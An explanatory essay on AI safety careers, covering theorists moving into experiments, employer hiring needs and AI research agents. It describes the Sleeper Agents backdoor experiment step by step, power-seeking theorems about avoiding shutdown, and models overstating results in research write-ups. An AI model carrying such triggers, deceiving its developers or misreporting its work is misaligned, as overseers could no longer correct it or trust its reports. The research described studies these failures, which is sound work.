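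Leike gives no figure for how long he took to retrain, but he already had a master's degree in computer science and had worked on software verification. At DeepMind, research engineers did much of the implementation, so he had to know how to code but didn't have to write much code. A theorist joining a small team without engineers would need to learn more.

Alex Turner moved from proving theorems about power-seeking to running experiments on neural networks. In a simple example of one idea in the theorems, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If all four outcomes get random rewards from the same distribution, there is a three-in-four chance that the best one requires staying on. Turner's doctoral thesis contains 281 theorems, many of them about when such arguments hold.

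Turner switched at the end of 2022, partly because AI was advancing quickly and partly because Turner was tired of arguing about theory online. In January 2023 Turner found a "cheese vector" in a network that steers a simulated mouse through a maze. Subtracting it from the network's activations made the mouse ignore the cheese. Turner and several trainees then used the same approach on GPT-2 XL, a language model. This work helped popularise the steering vectors described earlier. The first result came within weeks of the switch, but Turner had already trained game-playing agents for a 2020 paper.

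Turner's informal theory that a network has many goals, each triggered by particular situations, did carry over to experiments, where it gave Turner a reason to look for a separate cheese-seeking goal. The theorems were less useful. Turner now thinks they wrongly assume that a trained agent wants reward, and has sometimes imagined retracting the main paper. Experiments have corrected Turner's newer ideas too. Steering vectors raised some Gemini models' scores on a truthfulness test, but on the next version of those models the vectors did no better than well-written prompts, and the project ended.

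### Building the failure that a theory describes

Evan Hubinger co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* and spent three years as a research fellow at MIRI, where he studied how training might produce a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. When he moved to Anthropic in January 2023, he wrote in *Why I'm joining Anthropic* that he would divide his time between continued theoretical work and experiments, and that working closer to current models should improve both.

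He told Filan in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) about the best-known result, a paper called *Sleeper Agents*. Its title refers to models that behave well until a trigger appears. The team proceeded as follows:

1. They started with a model that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm.
2. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Some versions also learned from written examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process.
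3. They put the model through standard safety training, using only prompts set in 2023.
4. They changed the year to 2024 and checked whether the security holes came back.

In the largest models they did, and the deceptive reasoning made the behaviour harder to remove. The same reasoning made it easier to remove in the smallest models. Hubinger recalls that half the people he spoke to thought safety training would obviously have no effect on the 2024 behaviour and the other half thought it would obviously fix it, but neither group was right about every model.

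The team used theory to decide which failure to build and to understand why the model's reasoning mattered. The reasoning makes the model closer to one that deceives its developers to achieve a goal; without it, the experiment would more closely resemble an attacker poisoning the training data. But because the team trained the behaviour in deliberately, the experiment provides little evidence about how likely the behaviour is to arise by itself.

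Hubinger is also a weak example of retraining, because he had programmed professionally before he became a theorist. The résumé he published while at MIRI lists software jobs at Google, Yelp and Ripple, machine-learning research at two laboratories, and a programming language he had created.

Sam Marks is the nearest case to a pure mathematician starting afresh. Marks's academic home page lists a Harvard doctorate in May 2023 on p-adic Hodge theory, a branch of mathematics far removed from machine learning, followed by a postdoctoral job in interpretability. Marks had started the move before graduating. According to MATS's *Sam Marks*, Marks took part in the summer 2022 programme, which ran for five weeks online and eight in Berkeley, and now leads a safety team at Anthropic. *The Geometry of Truth*, an early interpretability paper by Marks and Tegmark, relied on carefully made sets of simple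 true and false statements, because critics had shown that earlier truth probes often failed on new kinds of data. Making such data sets is a skill that p-adic Hodge theory doesn't teach. The dates suggest a quick move, but they don't show how much programming Marks already knew.

### A theory that predicts what activations look like

Some theorists have used their existing theory to answer a question about a trained network. Computational mechanics, developed by physicists to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, describes what an ideal predictor has to keep track of. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used it to predict how a small model would arrange its activations, then checked the prediction against the model.

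Their main example is a hidden machine with three states. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 90%, or moves to one of the other two with probability 5% each. It then prints a letter. State 1 prints A 85% of the time, and B and C 7.5% of the time each. State 2 favours B and state 3 favours C in the same way. An observer who knows these rules but sees only the letters can work out how likely each state is:

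1. Before any letters appear, the observer's belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).
2. The machine prints A. The observer multiplies each probability by that state's chance of printing A, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).
3. The machine may now change state, so the belief shifts slightly, to about (0.77, 0.11, 0.11).
4. The machine prints B. Multiplying by each state's chance of printing B and rescaling gives about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

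Since the three probabilities add up to 1, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each new letter squeezes the whole triangle into a distorted copy of itself nearer one corner. Repeating this for every possible sequence produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller and smaller versions of itself.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next letter. They never showed it the states. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of ten letters, which was as much as the model could read at once. For each input they calculated the ideal belief b, recorded the model's activation vector a, which had 64 numbers, and fitted

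b ≈ Wa + c

This is much like the linear probe described earlier, but with three outputs and no squeezing function. W and c contain only 195 numbers in total, far too few to draw a fractal through tens of thousands of points unless the activations already contained it. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and a map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched the inputs, the map put every point near the centre of the triangle.

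But for this machine, knowing the chances of the next letter is equivalent to knowing the belief, so the model might have represented only those chances. The researchers therefore tried a process that prints two random bits and then a third bit that indicates whether they differ. An observer who knows that the next bit is random gives each value a 50% chance, and so does an observer who doesn't know where the groups of three begin. Their beliefs still differ, which will affect their predictions of later bits.

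The model represented such beliefs differently. Distances between ideal beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the model's representations, while distances between next-bit predictions explained 31%. The full pattern appeared only in the combined layers. This is consistent with the theory, because the last layer needs only enough information to predict the next bit.

The experiment needed only modest programming, since the model was tiny, a standard library recorded the activations, and the analysis was linear regression. The theory provided an exact target and a reason to choose the second process, but it didn't guarantee the result. Somebody had hand-built a transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the researchers had to run the experiment to find out what training produces. They didn't test whether the model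 uses the beliefs it represents.

### From toy models to larger ones

Language has far more hidden variables than these machines, and tracking them jointly is impractical. Ten independent variables with three values each have 59,049 combinations, so a joint belief takes 59,048 numbers, while ten separate beliefs take only 20. According to Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, a follow-up by Shai's group, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), found that small transformers keep a separate belief for each variable, in nearly perpendicular directions.

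In September 2026, a team that included Shai tested the theory on ordinary language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The team ran six open-weight models, the largest with nine billion parameters, on 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden machines. They designed 30 of the machines for the study, so the models had probably never seen them. At the best layer, linear probes explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in the ideal beliefs on parts of the sequences that weren't used to fit the probes.

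The team also tested whether the models use this information, a question left open in 2024. When they overwrote the beliefs in a model's later layers, its predictions moved towards those the new beliefs implied. Inserting random beliefs had no such effect. This is good evidence that the models use the information, at least to predict the next letter. Whether it also affects predictions further ahead is unresolved.

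The high probe scores call for some caution because probes also did surprisingly well on many sequences with only short-range patterns. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as accurately as a rule that uses the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues also selected machines with low randomness and distinctive patterns of belief, so results might be weaker on other machines.

Jerpelea's experiment is closer to real language. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while the experimenter steered it along one of eight directions arranged in a ring, occasionally switching to a neighbouring direction. A second model, with 110 million parameters, was trained from scratch on this text. A probe of that model explained 49% of the variation in the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was generated (R² = 0.49). The probe identified the current direction 57.7% of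 the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer. A control model whose training text jumped between directions at random reached an R² of 0.41, so most of the score came from recognising the eight directions, and only about 0.08 from learning how they followed one another.

Finding beliefs that nobody deliberately put into a model is even harder. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches large pretrained models for triangles and similar shapes, but warns that a group of latents can form such a shape because each covers a different part of some variable, so the shape alone doesn't show that the model is weighing up possibilities.

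Singular learning theory is another route from theorems to measurements. It studies how much a network's weights can change before its performance suffers. Suppose the loss (the measure of error) is lowest when a single weight w is zero, and rises by w² as w moves away from zero. The range of w that keeps the extra loss below ε then has width 2ε^½. If the loss rises by w⁴ instead, the width is 2ε^¼. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first range 100-fold but the second only tenfold. The exponent of ε, called the learning coefficient, is lower in the second case, and the theory links lower values to simpler solutions. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it by taking many small random steps around the trained weights and recording the loss. This requires practical judgement about step sizes and noise.

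The Alignment Research Center's practical tests are more modest, since its methods still work best on simple networks with random weights.

### What theorists lack and what they bring

Software engineering is probably the biggest obstacle for a theorist who wants to work at a large AI company. People interviewed by yams and colleagues said that even many developers risk being overwhelmed by such a company's codebase, and that capable experimenters from other fields can need six months or more to learn what safety work requires. A theorist who has written little code would presumably need longer. Neel Nanda, who had studied mathematics, spent a year on internships at three research groups before he joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours.

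Theorists also have to get used to working quickly and dropping ideas. Someone who has spent two years on a proof may find it hard to follow Nanda's advice to abandon a project after two weeks. yams and colleagues warn that people who start from big ideas are more prone to anchoring, or holding on to an initial view, than people who learn mainly from experiments.

Messy data make anchoring more dangerous, as Jerpelea's study shows. Averaging the activations for each of the eight directions produced a neat ring in the predicted order. But for a few words after each switch, the activations still reflected the previous direction, which was always a neighbour of the new one. This alone would pull the averages into a ring. When only text from before the first switch was used, the ring disappeared from the two main axes of variation. A targeted search then found a fainter ring, and the true order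 fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. A theorist who had stopped at the first result would have been right that there was a ring, but would have relied on evidence that the switches could have produced by themselves.

In return, theorists can say in advance what a result would mean. Shai and colleagues knew that their first process couldn't separate beliefs from next-letter predictions, and what kind of process could. An experimenter without the theory might have found a triangle in the activations and not known what to compare it with. *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025), a physicist's account of a first year at Anthropic, suggests that skill in running controlled experiments also carries over. It compares AI research to the discovery of Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume at a fixed temperature. Careful experiments that held other things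 constant gave people useful laws before they had a full theory.

We can't tell from these careers how often retraining works, because a handful of successes could come from six attempts or from 50. None of the people described here says retraining was a mistake. What they regret is in their theoretical work, where Leike spent time on technical details and Turner's theorems relied on an assumption about reward.

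Paul Christiano moved from theory to work on language models, then returned to theory. According to Filan (2021), he finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, then went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language-model alignment team. In *AMA*, Christiano says he left largely because he wanted to work on conceptual and theoretical problems, and that he had always expected to go back to them.

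## Which skills are employers short of now, and is that what the field needs?

The 2024 MATS report lists Christiano, Hubinger and Turner as examples of Connectors. Employers at the time admired such people but rarely wanted to hire more. They mostly wanted Iterators, who run experiments quickly. By late 2025, most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years.

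### Early 2024: a backlog of experiments

yams and colleagues spoke to researchers, funders and heads of organisations for between 30 minutes and two hours each. The priorities depended on the type of organisation:

| Employer or funder | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
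| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

Safety teams at AI companies had a long list of experiments they hadn't run, and questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Small organisations had usually formed around one founder's idea and needed people to test it, so they had little use for someone with a different idea. They began to run short of managers at around 20 employees. When asked whether another "big ideas" person would help, one interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, because many people had ideas that weren't good.

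A team can need one role most urgently and still need far more people in another. In the comments on the report, yams recalled interviewees asking for something like 50 Iterators, ten Amplifiers and one or two Connectors. A commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team objected that the team's most important vacancy was for a manager. yams saw no conflict, because one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. yams also thought that five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector would achieve more in interpretability than 30 Iterators.

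Because the interviews were anonymous, yams and colleagues published a distilled consensus, which doesn't show how many people held each view. They also focused on experimental work, so the low demand for Connectors is weak evidence about agent foundations, where they thought there were few jobs anyway.

### Late 2025: people who can work without supervision

When MATS Research interviewed 23 people in late 2025, technical employers still strongly preferred Iterators, but their main complaint was a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. If each senior researcher can supervise four juniors, a group with three senior researchers has room for 12. A thirteenth would leave everyone with less help, so the group would have to turn away promising juniors even if it had the money to pay them.

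Such employers look for people who can work independently from the start, and they want strong evidence before they hire. The most persuasive evidence is a reference from someone they trust who has worked with the candidate. Ordinary academic references count for little because, according to one complaint, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Even a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether someone can research independently or does well only under close supervision. Some employers wanted to observe candidates for longer, while others preferred four-week trials so they could assess four or five times as many people.

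MATS Research calls research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Employers value it so highly partly because supervisors are scarce. A junior researcher who picks a poor experiment needs a senior colleague to notice, and senior colleagues are already busy.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports a similar problem at other employers, where hiring managers struggled to find people who could own and lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. BlueDot runs introductory AI safety courses, and its interviews covered policy and communications as well as research.

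The 38 leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours instead had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Several thought that one to three years of relevant experience, plus a course or fellowship, could be enough for jobs outside technical research. These answers are compatible with MATS Research's findings, because the leaders were describing whole organisations and MATS Research asked mostly about researchers. The shortage of people with long experience is probably worst in jobs supervising technical work.

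### What 3,654 job postings can show

The job-board analysis from the first section covers postings from March 2023 to March 2026. It also has separate figures for 645 jobs at six AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek) and for 349 leadership jobs, identified by titles such as "director" and "head". A posting can have several tags, so the percentages don't add up to 100.

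| Skill tag | All postings | AI companies | Leadership jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 37% | 9% |
| Policy | 24% | 14% | 34% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 39% | 3% |
| Information security | 19% | 49% | 6% |

Information security, which includes protecting model weights from theft, is the most common tag on AI companies' job ads. Neither MATS study lists it among the main shortages, presumably because both focused on researchers. Someone who relied only on those studies' interviews would miss about half of the jobs these companies advertise.

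Just over half of the leadership jobs have a management tag and few have a research tag. These figures don't necessarily contradict the shortage of senior researchers, because a search for titles such as "director" can miss a research lead who supervises five people, and a job without a research tag may still call for some technical knowledge.

The published percentages pool all three years, so they can't show whether demand for a skill rose or fell. If the board carried the same number of postings each year, the pooled figure would be 20% both for a skill that rose from 10% of postings to 20% and then 30%, and for one that fell from 30% to 20% and then 10%.

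Splitting the postings by year would help, but the board only began tagging "strategy" separately in mid-2024, having previously included it under "operations". A yearly count could therefore show demand for operations falling when only the label had changed.

A change in which employers advertise could also be mistaken for a change in demand for skills. Outside the six AI companies, about 12% of postings have the information-security tag. If those companies' share of all postings rose from 10% to 30%, the overall share for information security would rise from about 16% to 23%, even if no employer wanted it more. A study of trends would have to compare similar employers over time.

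Postings also don't measure shortages. A job that attracts 50 excellent applicants in a week counts the same on the board as one that stays open for a year. A job advertised twice counts as two, and a single advertisement used to hire ten people counts as one. Interviews are better evidence of which jobs are hard to fill, though postings are better for estimating how many jobs there are and of what kind.

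### Do employers know what the field needs?

All these sources record what existing organisations want. If those organisations are working on the wrong problems, hiring the people they are short of may just lead to more work on those problems.

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the researcher John Wentworth argues that most safety researchers choose problems that are easy to make progress on over problems that humanity's survival may depend on. He compares them to the drunk in an old joke who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

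He illustrates the process with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when, for example, someone has tampered with the cameras people use to check on it. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees no way to make progress on it, and switches to technical governance. Bob works on debate and produces small but tangible results. He feels that he is making progress and funders can see his results, so he stays, without anyone having to decide that his problem matters more.

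Over time this could change a whole field. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easier one. Each year, 10% of those on the hard problem and 60% of those on the easier one get results good enough to win another year's funding. After two years, one person is left on the hard problem and 36 on the easier one, regardless of which problem matters more.

Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A third newcomer, Carol, briefly sees the central difficulty of Alice's problem, can't think of where to begin, and turns to something easier. She then justifies the switch, for example by telling herself that partial progress will be useful or that future AI systems will handle the hard part. Wentworth would rather recruit people who can see how to start on such problems, which he thinks takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. He thinks reaching that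 level takes years of technical study, and that most students who enter through university clubs haven't reached it. He would also like these recruits to form a community largely separate from the present one.

This is nearly the opposite of what employers told MATS in 2024. But Wentworth's argument shows only that funding and quick feedback can favour easy problems, and he accepts that those might still be the right ones. He assumes that most current work is misdirected and leaves the case for that to other essays. One reader who sympathised with the charge still accused him of a nirvana fallacy, for comparing real work with an ideal alternative that nobody has.

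There is some evidence that funders influence which research and researchers are selected. Funders told yams and colleagues that they would prefer more proposals on a few established research directions to proposals on many speculative new ones. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said on the podcast Into AI Safety that in its early days MATS tried to work out how its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, made decisions, and assembled a committee of the kinds of experts the funder consulted. That committee helps choose the mentors, and the mentors choose the fellows.

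Kidd rejected the suggestion that MATS picks mentors to please funders. He said Coefficient Giving now trusts MATS's process and that MATS reserves places for less popular ideas. Even so, the same circle of experts influences which research gets funded and who gets trained and hired, so when employers, mentors and funders all favour the same skills, their opinions aren't independent.

### Is incremental work enough?

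Another researcher, Richard Ngo, made a related criticism, mainly of other work, in response to Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability. Ngo thinks large parts of the field no longer try to solve misalignment, and settle for making it slightly less likely or persuading politicians to worry about it. In Ngo's view, researchers who must explain in advance how their work will be useful within ten years are unlikely to make a fundamental discovery. Newton couldn't have predicted how mechanics would change the world before working out the theory.

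One researcher replied that many researchers don't think they must understand intelligence from first principles to reduce the danger substantially. They expect a series of partial measures to do a lot of good, which is how nearly all progress has come about. Another researcher agreed, adding that a fundamentally new approach might reduce the risk even more or might waste a lot of time.

Both sides rely on selective history. Newton is famous, but few people remember those who followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing. MIRI's ambitious attempt to build AI that people could understand from the start largely failed, by MIRI's own account. Most incremental progress, meanwhile, has come in fields where people could see a mistake and try again, as engineers did after bridges fell down. Researchers may not get that chance if an AI system hides its failures until it is too powerful to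 correct.

The dispute therefore depends partly on whether dangerous systems will fail in ways that researchers can observe first in weaker ones. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports the incremental side, because researchers saw a test going wrong and partly corrected it before release, but it is less reassuring about a future model whose failures they can't detect.

Employers' demand is a reasonable guide to how many people existing agendas can use, but a poor one to how many new agendas the field needs, because nobody is hiring for agendas that don't exist yet. Even someone who thinks Wentworth is probably wrong has reason to give some support to people without quick results, since employers and grantmakers will tend to drop them. These interviews and job postings can't show how much support would be right.

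### What AI agents do well

AI agents are changing the value of all these skills. Some teams at frontier companies told MATS Research that their work had completely changed in three years. Employers said senior engineers got much more out of AI agents than juniors did, because they could see when the generated code was badly designed and explain how to fix it. Juniors often accepted the code, and someone had to rewrite it later. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they fit the shortage of senior people.

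AI agents are strongest where they can measure success. Chen and colleagues chose ten alignment failures that public benchmarks already measure and set agents to work on them. The agents did no better when they started from experienced researchers' ideas, so a person who supplies a promising first idea may add nothing on this kind of problem. Chen and colleagues contrasted these failures with problems that are hard to supervise, including Alice's problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

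Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested whether models can also decide which experiments to run. They set 20 models the same eight AI research problems, several times each, and allowed up to 40 hours on one powerful GPU per attempt. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent did all the coding. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt for comparison. The measure was

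multiplier = expert's GPU time / model's GPU time,

with both times taken at the point where they reached the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3. It would therefore need about 17 hours to match what took an expert 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, or from roughly 35 hours down to nine.

Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, while their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months. The models' speed at reaching a good result is therefore improving faster than their ability to go beyond it. An Iterator's judgement about which experiment to run next is becoming somewhat less scarce, but Jaffe and Sherburn still chose the eight problems themselves, and they picked ones with quick feedback and clear scores.

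### What they do less well

Models do worse when they have to judge an idea before anyone has tested it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two safety research proposals was better. To get reliable answers for comparison, they did the following:

1. An AI model wrote the proposals, in response to questions such as those behind real research projects.
2. Experienced safety researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5.
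3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which a researcher felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs.

Another researcher would agree with the preferred answer an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the 95% interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%. Most of the other models did no better than guessing, by the usual statistical standard.

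The gap may come partly from a fixable flaw in the models. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about four of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues suspect that in those cases models give too much weight to how closely each proposal answers the question. They think future models could close the gap.

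Employers who hire for taste may partly be hiring people who share their opinions. Before discussion, the benchmark's human researchers had an estimated agreement of only 53%. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but others were real differences over what would work. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark can't show who was right.

Tests in other fields have found different weaknesses in models. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on research available in 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose the right general tasks and methods but rarely the specific approaches that researchers pursued.

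Matching later papers is an imperfect test, since a good idea might be one nobody else had. But experts who reviewed proposals without knowing where they came from gave the lowest marks to AI ideas that matched no human paper. Models therefore seem to have trouble turning a broad direction into a good specific plan when they can't learn from results along the way. In TasteVal, by contrast, they could run experiments and adjust to the results.

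Even with experiments to learn from, models can struggle to invent something new. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) tested whether models could develop a training method as good as a recent human one. Of two models that hadn't seen the human method, one achieved 15% of that method's improvement and the other 2%. Both also overstated their results in their write-ups, which would have misled a supervisor who trusted what they wrote.

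### Which skills automation favours

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, proposes handing AI systems the tasks whose success anyone can measure with a number. People would then have more time to decide which numbers matter, work out how future systems might cause harm and interpret surprising results. This could help with the problem Wentworth describes, by freeing people to look away from the streetlight. It could also make the problem worse, if agents produce so many measurable results that funders and employers pay even less attention to everything else.

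The effects differ between agendas. Interpretability researchers and evaluators can delegate much of their experiment code, so coding fast becomes less valuable and catching false results more valuable. METR, for example, measured longer time horizons, but its staff didn't find model-written evaluation designs useful. In oversight research, an agent can write the survey and analyse the answers, but someone still has to find out whether the human participants understood the task. Theorists can get proofs with less effort, so they spend more of their time on definitions. In governance, employers expect people skills to stay valuable, because writing memos faster won't win over an official who distrusts the adviser.

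Automation's effect on the need for information security skills is harder to judge. AI systems can look for weaknesses in code, but attackers can use them too, so automation could speed up security work and also create more of it. The job posting data end in March 2026 and can't show which effect is larger.

Employers told MATS Research that they expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. This may suit each employer but worsen the shortage across the field. According to yams and colleagues, Iterators develop taste by running many experiments and discussing the results with others. If AI agents run the experiments and organisations hire fewer juniors, fewer people will get the practice that produces senior researchers. Juniors might learn by supervising agents instead, but they would first have to recognise the bad code and overstated results they now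 tend to accept.

### How far to trust the forecasts

There is little evidence that employers can predict which skills they will need, mainly because nobody has checked their predictions. Those they made in 2024 showed no consistent trend. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally assessed this. Its impression was that the three types were still useful, but that AI companies were now looking for something closer to a mixture of Connector and Iterator.

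The two-year forecast about Connectors can't be checked until late 2027. MATS Research says that a majority of the technical organisations it interviewed expected the change, but doesn't say how many did. The 2024 and 2025 studies also used separate sets of interviews, so some of the apparent shift could come from asking different people.

The forecast assumes that AI will take over routine experiments before it takes over choosing research directions. The tests from 2026 mostly support that order, but they don't show how long the gap will last. In less than a year, models went from well below the best human experts at designing experiments to above them. If they improve as quickly at choosing problems, a Connector who spends five years developing that skill may no longer have an advantage. The same risk comes sooner for someone who learns only to run experiments quickly.

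Connectors could also become more valuable without getting more job offers. If most small organisations need only one founder with a research vision, a new Connector may have to start another organisation, which takes management and fundraising skills as well as ideas. Kidd said this route is much less clear than the one for researchers, who can publish a good paper and get a reference from a respected supervisor.
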